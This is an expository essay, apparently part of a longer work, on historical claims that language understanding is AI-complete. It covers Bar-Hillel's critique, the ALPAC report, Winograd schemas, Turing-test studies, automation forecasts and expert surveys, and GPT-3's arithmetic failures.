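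A "pen" can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Readers told that a toy box is in the pen pick the enclosure without noticing the choice, because they know a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Dictionaries and grammars do not contain this information about size. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out the right meaning.

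Bar-Hillel was attacking an idea of Warren Weaver, a mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who also draw on their own knowledge. A program that relied on neighbouring words would translate "pen" correctly in "The pen was in the inkstand" and wrongly in "The inkstand was in the pen".

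Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this would require a "universal encyclopedia", and that even that would fall short. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

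Bar-Hillel also warned against being impressed by partial success. He estimated that a twenty-word Russian sentence might start with tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program settled sixteen of the words and left three possible meanings for each of the other four, only 3⁴, or 81, renderings would remain. He expected resolving what remained to take many times as much effort as getting that far, and thought a few per cent could never be resolved.

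Margaret Masterman, who ran a language research group in Cambridge, saw Bar-Hillel's critique before it was published and disagreed with it. She argued that a lower goal, "reasonably idiomatic" automatic translation, was feasible (Masterman 1959). But Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard specialist in machine translation, accepted the main outlines of the critique (Oettinger 1963).

Bar-Hillel was right that translating the sentence requires knowledge of the sizes of things, or at least something that does the same job. He did not foresee that a program could pick this up from text without anyone writing the encyclopedia. Language models use the surrounding words, much as Weaver proposed, together with patterns learned from billions of other sentences. They now translate the pen sentence correctly, but this is weak evidence by itself because people have discussed that sentence in print for more than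 sixty years. Bar-Hillel's demonstration is in an appendix to his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, which also has a section on the "overestimation of statistics".

### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the American government, which had funded machine translation research for about ten years, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee's *Language and Machines* (1966), usually called the ALPAC report, concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

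The committee printed four machine translations of the same Russian article on space biology. Their mistakes show that Bar-Hillel's ambiguities occur in ordinary scientific prose. In one translation, guinea pigs, which are literally "little sea pigs" in Russian, became "the maritime piglets". Another had "cages of different fabrics" instead of "cells of different tissues", because the Russian words for cell and tissue can also mean cage and fabric.

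The committee also cited a test in which people read Russian documents in human and machine translations. With unedited machine translations of physics papers, readers worked 21 per cent more slowly and understood 29 per cent less. Human editing reduced the loss of comprehension to 13 per cent but took time and money. The Georgetown group, which gave the 1954 demonstration, needed editors when it tried to produce useful translations in 1962, and the edited translations took longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. The 1954 translations had been more readable than the output ten years later because the group had chosen sentences to suit the program.

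ALPAC judged machine translation mainly on economic grounds. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work, more than it spent in a year on all its translation, and there was no shortage of human translators. The committee wanted research on language to continue and did not claim that machines would never translate well. But it quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who thought the field had reached a "semantic barrier" and that machines would have to "understand" a text to translate it adequately. After the report, American funding for machine translation fell sharply.

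Rough translation nevertheless came into wide use in the late 1990s. The programs still made many mistakes of this kind, but a reader who wants the gist of a web page can tolerate them.

### SHRDLU and the Winograd schemas

Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, avoided the need for encyclopedic knowledge by limiting his program to a very small world. SHRDLU, finished around 1970, conversed in typed English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. It could obey an instruction to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it in the box. The program worked out what "it" referred to, asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous, and could explain why it had moved something.

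SHRDLU arguably understood English within its tiny world, but Winograd had given it a complete description of everything a sentence could be about. That world was a closed domain in Narayanan's sense, like chess. Researchers could not extend the method to ordinary conversation because they would have had to describe each new subject by hand, a task Bar-Hillel had dismissed.

Winograd's thesis also contained a sentence that became more influential than the program: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is replaced by "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The two versions have the same grammatical structure, so a reader can't use grammar to tell which group "they" refers to.

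In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test made of such pairs, which he called Winograd schemas. In one of his examples, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or, in the other version, too small. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes Levesque's rules and what became of the test.

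Levesque excluded pairs that a program could solve by simple tricks. A sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant would not qualify, since pills cannot be pregnant. Nor would one about a racing car that passes a bus because "it" is going fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Examiners would choose one sentence from each pair at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" would be right half the time, while people score about 95 per cent.

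Winograd schemas were surprisingly hard to write. Ernest Davis of New York University, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences.

### How the tests fell

| Date | Best result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 60 pronoun problems from a public contest |
| 2018 | No better than always giving the commonest answer | Schemas rewritten as true-or-false questions |
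| May 2019 | 72.5% | 273 sentences from the standard collection |
| June 2019 | 89.0% | Schemas rewritten as true-or-false questions |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | 273 sentences from the standard collection |

Most entrants in the 2016 contest used hand-written knowledge and did no better than chance on new examples. The successful systems of 2019 were language models with no hand-written facts about suitcases or councilmen. Their developers had usually trained them further on similar pronoun problems.

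The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in a February 2011 email to Davis that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would solve the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the challenge, now think he was right. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve these pronouns because people seem to use it. They concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but did not adequately measure common sense.

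Some of the sentences were also flawed. In 37 of the 273, simple word associations reveal the answer, as when a fallen tree goes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would average only (37 + 118)/273, or 57 per cent, so these associations explain very little of the 90 per cent score. In a 2021 analysis, Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed the high scores to lenient scoring, subtler clues in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked from the training text. Scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these factors. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the analysis covered models trained specifically on such problems, so it does not settle what later, more general models can do.

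Harder tests followed, and language models came to score well on most of them too. WinoGrande had about 44,000 problems in the style of Winograd's, written by paid members of the public and filtered to remove those with obvious clues. HellaSwag asked which of four endings best continued a description of an everyday scene. The wrong endings were chosen because the models of 2019 often mistook them for the right one. Those models scored below 48 per cent, while people scored above 95. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag and 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande.

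### The Turing test

Levesque had offered his schemas as a replacement for the Turing test, which had a poor reputation by then. In 2014 the organisers of one contest declared Eugene Goostman the winner. Goostman was a simple chatbot that claimed to be a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which helped excuse its bad English and ignorance.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a much more careful version. Each interrogator spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen assigned the machines at random, registered their plan in advance, and tested two separate groups of participants.

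| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Interrogators correctly identified the human 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 and 79 per cent of the time against GPT-4o. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so they picked GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than chance. Turing had forecast that by about 2000 interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. This came true about twenty-five years late, and only for some models.

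*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported an earlier experiment by the same two researchers. That test was easier for the machine because interrogators spoke to only one partner and had nobody to compare it with. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and real people 67 per cent of the time.

GPT-4o scored slightly lower on the Turing test than ELIZA, a program that mostly turns the user's own statements into questions. Nobody thinks ELIZA understands English better than GPT-4o, so the test must depend heavily on something other than understanding. The instructions also mattered a great deal. A well-informed and polite assistant is easy to recognise as a machine, and GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of its games without the persona.

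In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy offered a proof that the Turing test is AI-complete. He imagined an oracle that can give any answer some human mind could give. He defined a problem as AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a program can efficiently convert every other problem the oracle can solve into a case of it. The Turing test meets this definition because an interrogator can pose any such problem as a question. Chess is not AI-complete because a starting position can encode too little information to represent all of these problems.

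Yampolskiy's proof and the result for GPT-4.5 are compatible. The proof assumes that the interrogator can ask anything and that the machine always answers as well as a person. An interrogator with five minutes can ask only a few questions, and most people use them for small talk.

### Was the argument wrong, or were the tests too easy?

If the argument for AI-completeness was false, its most doubtful step is the last, from having knowledge to being able to use it for everything. People can know a great deal about chess and still play badly. Early language models conversed fluently but failed at arithmetic, and later ones lost track of what they were doing in long tasks. Shapiro also counted vision, robotics, learning and general problem-solving as AI-complete. If each of these required full human intelligence, they should all have arrived at about the same time. Instead, machines could sort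 photographs years before they could converse, and there are still no capable household robots.

Defenders of the argument can reply that nobody has completely solved any of these problems. Shapiro wrote that vision counts as AI-complete if one takes "interpreting" an image "broadly enough". By the same standard, a machine that fully understands a request for a proof must be able to supply the proof. This standard defends the argument but makes it true almost by definition, so the argument cannot be used to predict when machines will translate or converse well enough for ordinary use.

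Bostrom's version of the argument is harder to dismiss because he allowed for a short step between language and general ability. That step looked long in 2022, but by 2025, only three years after ChatGPT, language models had reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The case that the argument was basically correct is therefore stronger now than it was in 2022. Its defenders still have to explain the gaps, such as the short computer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* that were difficult for AI agents in 2026.

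Others think the machines never acquired language in the relevant sense. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages passing through it. When one islander, chased by a bear, asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected words to things. The same year, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The model wrote that the drinker was now dead. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table.

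Language models now handle all three examples, and they could handle LeCun's table by the end of the year in which he mentioned it. Bender and Koller also made the deeper claim that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, so text alone can never supply it. Correct answers cannot refute this claim, but if no answer could count against it, it also cannot be used to predict which abilities machines will gain.

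Kocijan and colleagues made the more testable suggestion of replacing short multiple-choice questions with larger tasks, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Both had become ordinary uses of language models by 2025.

Some common-sense tests remained hard for models for longer. SimpleBench, from 2024, has questions that look like puzzles but depend on noticing something obvious. One asks how many whole ice cubes are left in a frying pan after several minutes of cooking, and includes enough numbers to tempt the solver into arithmetic, but the answer is none because the ice melts. People averaged 83.7 per cent and the best model of the time 41.7, but by late 2025 the best model had reached about 76. Li and colleagues' results on object permanence suggest that failures were more persistent in tests that used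 pictures.

The tests did measure less than understanding, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since language models went on to pass many tests that their critics had expected them to fail. A remark by Bar-Hillel suggests a better one. He conceded that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare, and that a page or even a whole scientific article might contain none. His argument was about translating every sentence as reliably as a qualified human translator, which may well require knowledge with no clear limit. Translating most sentences, or making small talk for five minutes, requires much less. The people who called language AI-complete were thinking of the hardest sentences, but a program can become widely used once it handles the common ones.

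## How well did forecasts of the 2010s get the order right?

Forecasters in the 2010s expected machines to take over clerical and simple manual work first, and writing, illustration, programming and advanced mathematics much later. They were roughly right about clerical work and wrong about most of the rest. They also used better methods than the enthusiasts of the 1950s. Economists rated hundreds of occupations for their risk of automation, and one survey asked AI researchers to predict when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, so we can see where they went wrong.

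### What economists expected

Forecasts of the 2010s built on *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), in which the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane tried to explain how computers had changed American jobs since the 1960s. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules written by a programmer. By that definition, bookkeeping is routine even though it takes training, but driving a truck through city traffic, which most adults could learn, is not.

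| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental work | Bookkeeping, simple bank-teller work: computers replace people | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, management: computers help people |
| Manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly: machines replace people | Cleaning, truck driving: computers make little difference |

The reasoning goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. A programmer cannot give a computer the rules for recognising a face if nobody can state them. This reasoning explained the past well: Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated that it accounted for about 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

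The forecast that computers would struggle with tasks people cannot explain worked only while people had to write the rules. A neural network learns from examples, so its developers do not need to know how people recognise faces. In a 2004 book, Levy and Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that was very hard to program. Six years later, Google announced that its experimental cars had been driving themselves on Californian roads.

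Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, took this change into account in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They thought machine learning could eventually handle almost any task that did not run into one of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Their method had three steps:

- At a workshop in Oxford, they and other machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, assuming plenty of data and the best existing equipment.
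- They described every occupation by nine scores from an American government database. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented the first bottleneck. Originality and knowledge of fine arts represented the second, and persuasion, negotiation, social perceptiveness and caring for others the third.
- They trained a program to predict the labels from the scores, then used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.

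Occupations with a probability above 70 per cent employed 47 per cent of American workers. Frey and Osborne estimated what would be technically possible over "perhaps a decade or two", though newspapers often reported the figure as a forecast of job losses. The decimal places in the probabilities also suggested too much precision, because the program could only extend the opinions behind the 70 labels to similar jobs. If the workshop misjudged creative work, the probabilities for all creative jobs would be wrong too.

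Ten years later, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a different kind of rating in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a worker needed without loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 judged the tasks separately. About 80 per cent of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19 per cent had jobs in which at least half were.

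| Occupation | Chance of being automatable (Frey and Osborne) | Exposed tasks, broadest measure (Eloundou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 4% | All |
| Mathematicians | 5% | All |
| Tax preparers | 99% | All |
| Short-order cooks | 94% | None |
| Dishwashers | 77% | None |

The ranking reversed for writers, mathematicians and kitchen workers, but tax preparers and many other clerical workers were near the top both times. The two columns also measure different things, since a mathematician who works twice as fast with a language model still has a job, possibly a better one.

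Records of use fit the later ranking better. In early 2025, Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, matched about four million conversations with the model to occupational tasks. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 37 per cent of the conversations, although only about 3 per cent of American workers have such jobs. Arts and media tasks made up 10 per cent, and farming, fishing and forestry 0.1 per cent. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so the computing share is probably too high for AI in general, but correcting for this could not plausibly put farm work ahead of writing.

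The effects on employment are harder to see. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* Their first version, from August 2025, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations showed no such fall. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records and found no effect larger than 1 per cent on average pay or hours. Both findings can be true, since a firm can hire fewer beginners while everyone else's pay stays the same. The collapse of exposed occupations that many readers of Frey and Osborne had feared did not happen in either country.

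### Was creativity a bottleneck?

Most people who followed technology in the early 2010s would have agreed with Frey and Osborne about creative work. In 2014 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told a conference that a computer doctor would beat a human one at number-crunching, but that computers were nowhere near good at cases requiring "judgment or creativity or empathy". In October 2023, by then running OpenAI, he told the same conference that creativity had been easier for AI than people thought. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) compares the two remarks.

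By then, image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had been open to the public for more than a year, and people were using ChatGPT to write poems. Programs that produced whole songs with vocals, such as Suno, became popular in the following months.

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) tested whether people could tell ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets. They gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT had written in the same poet's style. The poets ranged from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, and the researchers used the first poems ChatGPT produced instead of picking the best. Participants were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, with 696 people, ChatGPT's poems got higher ratings for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, but lower ones when participants were told that a machine had written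 them. Few of the participants read much poetry, and the researchers suspected that they liked ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to understand.

The blogger Scott Alexander ran a similar test with pictures in 2024. About 11,000 readers judged whether each of fifty images was made by a human or an AI, and the median score was 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. He had left out AI pictures with obvious faults, so the result applies to carefully selected output.

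In 2025, the music streaming company Deezer commissioned a survey in which 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks, two of them made by AI. 97 per cent failed to tell which were which. That is less striking than it sounds, because if passing meant labelling all three correctly, someone tossing a coin for each track would fail 87.5 per cent of the time.

Expert readers were harder to please. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked ten writing experts to judge 48 stories, twelve from *The New Yorker* and the rest by language models, on fourteen pass-or-fail tests of creativity. The models' stories passed a third to a tenth as often as the professionals' stories.

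Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon returned to the question in 2025. Graduates of creative writing programmes and language models each wrote passages of up to 450 words imitating fifty award-winning authors, and 159 readers compared them blind. When the models were given only instructions and examples, the experts among the readers strongly preferred the human versions. When the researchers trained ChatGPT further on one author's complete works, the experts preferred its versions, by a wide margin for fidelity of style and a narrower one for quality.

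Machines can produce short works that please ordinary readers and sometimes experts, which refutes what Altman said in 2014. These works don't show that machines can sustain a novel or invent a style. A poem in the manner of Plath imitates a style she had already developed, and a 450-word story has little room for its plot to go wrong.

There is also some evidence that AI makes creative work more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas better on average, but those stories were more similar to each other than the unaided ones were. A judge who sees one story at a time can't notice this, so blind comparisons of single works probably overstate how original AI is.

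### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers about particular tasks. The survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21 per cent) responded.

The survey covered 32 narrow tasks, and each respondent saw four of them at random. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a task being feasible to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table uses the answers given in years, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress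 in AI* (2016), and lists the tasks in the order the respondents expected. The last column comes from a later attempt to score the forecasts.

| Task | 10% chance (years from 2016) | 50% | 90% | Done by February 2023? (Levermore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | Yes |
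| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 3 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Answer simple factual questions using the web | 3 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Fold laundry like a clothing-shop employee | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | No |
| Provide telephone banking | 3 | 6 | 10 | No |
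| Write a good school history essay | 2 | 7 | 15 | No |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 3 | 7 | 15 | No |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture | 4.5 | 8 | 20 | No |
| Beat the best Go players after the same number of games | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | No |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 3 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 4 | 10 | 17.5 | Yes |
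| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 5 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 5 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| Translate speech after learning the language from subtitled films | 5 | 10 | 15 | No |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 5 | 10 | 15 | No |
| Match a novice at any computer game within 10 minutes | 5 | 10 | 15 | No |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 5 | 10 | 15 | No |
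| Assemble any LEGO set | 5 | 10 | 15 | No |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 5 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 5 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 5 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Create a US top-forty song | 5 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Produce a song that passes as a given artist's | 5 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 5 | 10 | 20 | No |
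| Translate a newly discovered language from one parallel text | 10 | 20 | 50 | No |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 10 | 30 | 50 | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 15 | 35 | 55 | No |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 10 | 50 | 90 | No |

Fifteen of the 32 tasks have a median of exactly ten years. Respondents evidently favored the round number, so it is hard to tell from the survey what order they expected within this group. The samples were also small, with between 24 and 52 people considering each task and only about half of them answering this version of the question.

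The forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. Asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a top-forty song, the median respondent said in ten years. Respondents who were asked instead for the chance of this happening within ten years gave a median of 27.5 per cent. Grace and colleagues averaged the two kinds of answer, which moved the forecast for the school essay from 2023 to 2026. It isn't clear which wording gives better forecasts.

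### Scoring the forecasts

Levermore (2023) used the Brier score, a standard measure of how far probabilities were from what happened. For each of *N* forecasts, take the stated probability *p* and subtract the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then square the differences and average them:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Levermore's experts scored 0.21. He rounded their forecasts down to the last probability they had reached after five and a half years, with a minimum of 10 per cent, and allowed one more year for a laboratory to do the work. It is easy to rebuild the score from his table:

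- Poker had a 90 per cent forecast and happened, which adds 0.01.
- Seven tasks had 50 per cent forecasts. Each adds 0.25 whatever happened, or 1.75 altogether.
- Eighteen tasks had 10 per cent forecasts and did not happen, adding 0.18.
- Six tasks had 10 per cent forecasts but did happen. Each adds 0.81, or 4.86 altogether.

The total penalty is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. More than 70 per cent of it comes from the last six tasks. Five of these involve language or code: writing Python, transcribing speech, explaining game moves, and answering two kinds of open question. The sixth was showing a scene from a new angle.

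To test whether the experts had the order right, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks. The shuffled forecasts got a worse score, 0.31, and he concluded that the experts had generally known which areas would progress fastest. He also found that they would have scored worse if they had predicted that every task would take 50% longer, or a third less time, so they seem to have judged the overall pace fairly well.

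The evidence about order is weaker than he thought, because he shuffled the forecasts only once and happened to get a bad score. Averaged over all possible shuffles, his rounded forecasts would score about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine would do at least as well as the experts did. A forecaster with no opinion about order, who gave every task the same 28 per cent chance, would have scored 0.216, compared with the experts' 0.2125 before rounding. Knowing which tasks were easier therefore improved the experts' score by only about 0.003.

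Even that result depends on some doubtful judgements. Levermore marked the school essay as not done in February 2023, when ChatGPT had been writing them for three months. He also marked the Atari task as not done, although DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the standard human scores on all 57 games in 2020. Marking either task as done would raise the score by 0.025, and marking both would raise it to 0.26, which is worse than answering 50 per cent throughout. Levermore acknowledged that his judgements were subjective, and thought the true number of completed tasks could be from 7 to 15.

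He judged that text generation and coding had come sooner than the experts expected, and games and robotics later. But several of the game tasks limited how much the machine could practise, to ten or twenty minutes, or to as many games of Go as a professional plays in a lifetime. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000. The experts overestimated how quickly machines would learn from little practice, which is different from overestimating their skill at games.

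### The same tasks in 2026

The ten-year median forecasts reached their target date in mid-2026. Here are thirteen of the tasks again, with the date by which respondents had expected AI to have an even chance of doing each one.

| Task | Expected | Feasible by October 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 2 | 2021 | Doubtful | In 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, but it did not play from video |
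| Folding laundry | 2021 | Probably not | Robots fold clothes in demonstrations, usually more slowly than people |
| Telephone banking | 2022 | Doubtful | Software handles common requests, but unusual ones still cause trouble |
| Translation | 2023 | Yes | Language models translate most popular languages well |
| School essay | 2023 | Yes | Language models have done this since about 2022 |
| Simple Python programs | 2026 | Yes | Language models have done this since about 2021 |
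| Reading aloud | 2026 | Doubtful | Copied voices fool ordinary listeners, but the task specified an expert |
| All Atari games | 2026 | Yes | Agent57, 2020 |
| Any LEGO set | 2026 | Probably not | Robots have assembled only simple models |
| 5 km race | 2026 | Probably | A humanoid robot beat the human record time for a half-marathon in April 2026 |
| Top-forty song | 2026 | Doubtful | AI songs have reached smaller charts |
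| Best-selling novel | 2046 | Doubtful | Blind tests have used only short passages |
| Putnam competition | 2051 | Yes | In 2025 DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, when the best human score was 90 |

Some of the doubtful cases could be decided either way. Nadine Lavan and colleagues (2025) found that listeners judged copies of real people's voices to be human 58 per cent of the time, and genuine recordings 62 per cent of the time. The listeners were members of the public hearing short clips, and a voice actor's performance of a whole chapter would be a harder test. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in 2025 after introducing a voice system for telephone banking, then reversed the decision and admitted that it still needed the staff. That is evidence about one bank's system, but the survey question was about what the best laboratories could build.

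The song task is also hard to judge, because it only required a song "good enough" for the top forty, and many such songs never get there. In November 2025 a track by Breaking Rust, an AI act, topped *Billboard*'s chart of country downloads, where a few thousand sales can be enough to reach number one.

The respondents' clearest mistake was expecting machines to fold laundry about thirty years before matching the best young mathematicians in the Putnam competition, when in fact the mathematics came first. But the running robot arrived almost exactly when they expected, so they were not too optimistic about every kind of physical skill.

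### How later surveys moved the dates

AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. Each time it also asked about high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour. The first is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second when the same is true of every occupation.

| When researchers answered | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labour |
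|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast changed very little in the 2022 survey. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first gave the date as 2059, which AI Impacts later corrected to 2060. The large change came in the autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the figures from the fourth round, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, more than eighteen months after the 1,580 respondents answered. The respondents probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its sample from.

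The dates in the two columns are more than fifty years apart in every round, although they should be close together, since an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. The researchers who run the surveys can't fully explain the gap. The dates are therefore more useful for showing how opinion changed than for predicting when either event will happen.

Forecast dates for single tasks moved much less than those for general milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts from 2022 and 2023 for the same 32 tasks. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year, while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved by thirteen years. This may be partly because the survey kept tasks that machines had arguably already done, and their dates had little room to move.

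The forecast dates for a few tasks did change a lot between 2016 and 2023. The dates below combine answers to both ways of asking the question, so the 2016 dates differ slightly from the medians given earlier. The 2023 dates for the song and the novel come from IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024).

| Task | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A song that passes as a given artist's | 2027 | About 2027 |
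| Working out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 | 2035 |
| A best-selling novel or story | 2049 | About 2030 |
| Theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2045 |

The researchers now expected machines to write a novel nearly twenty years earlier than they had previously forecast, and before machines could work out the laws of a simulated world. They revised their forecasts for writing more than those for other tasks after seeing language models write.

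AI researchers were slower to revise their view of their own kind of work. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked them to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Earlier that year, Eloundou and colleagues had rated every task of a mathematician as exposed to language models.

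## Why did fluent text come before reliable arithmetic and proof?

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could write several paragraphs of good English but usually got the sum of two four-digit numbers wrong. Computers have done exact arithmetic since the 1940s, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces. Turing had assumed that a machine imitating a person would have to be programmed to make arithmetic mistakes, but GPT-3 made them without being programmed to.

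In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "Perhaps not". He pointed out that people's neurons also do rapid calculations, but nobody can use those calculations directly to add up a grocery bill. In the same list of speculations, he guessed that only a generally intelligent program would ever beat everyone at chess, which Deep Blue later disproved. But his guess about addition was right for language models, because the chip multiplies the numbers that represent the network's connections, while the network receives the digits in a user's question only as text.

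### Why language models were bad at sums

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports how often the model was right when the prompt included some solved examples:

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 9.9% |

GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers, since OpenAI searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found fewer than 1 per cent of them. But GPT-3 had not learned a general method either, because its accuracy fell sharply at four digits. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on such models, adds that the models' accuracy depended heavily on how often the numbers in a problem appeared in ordinary text.

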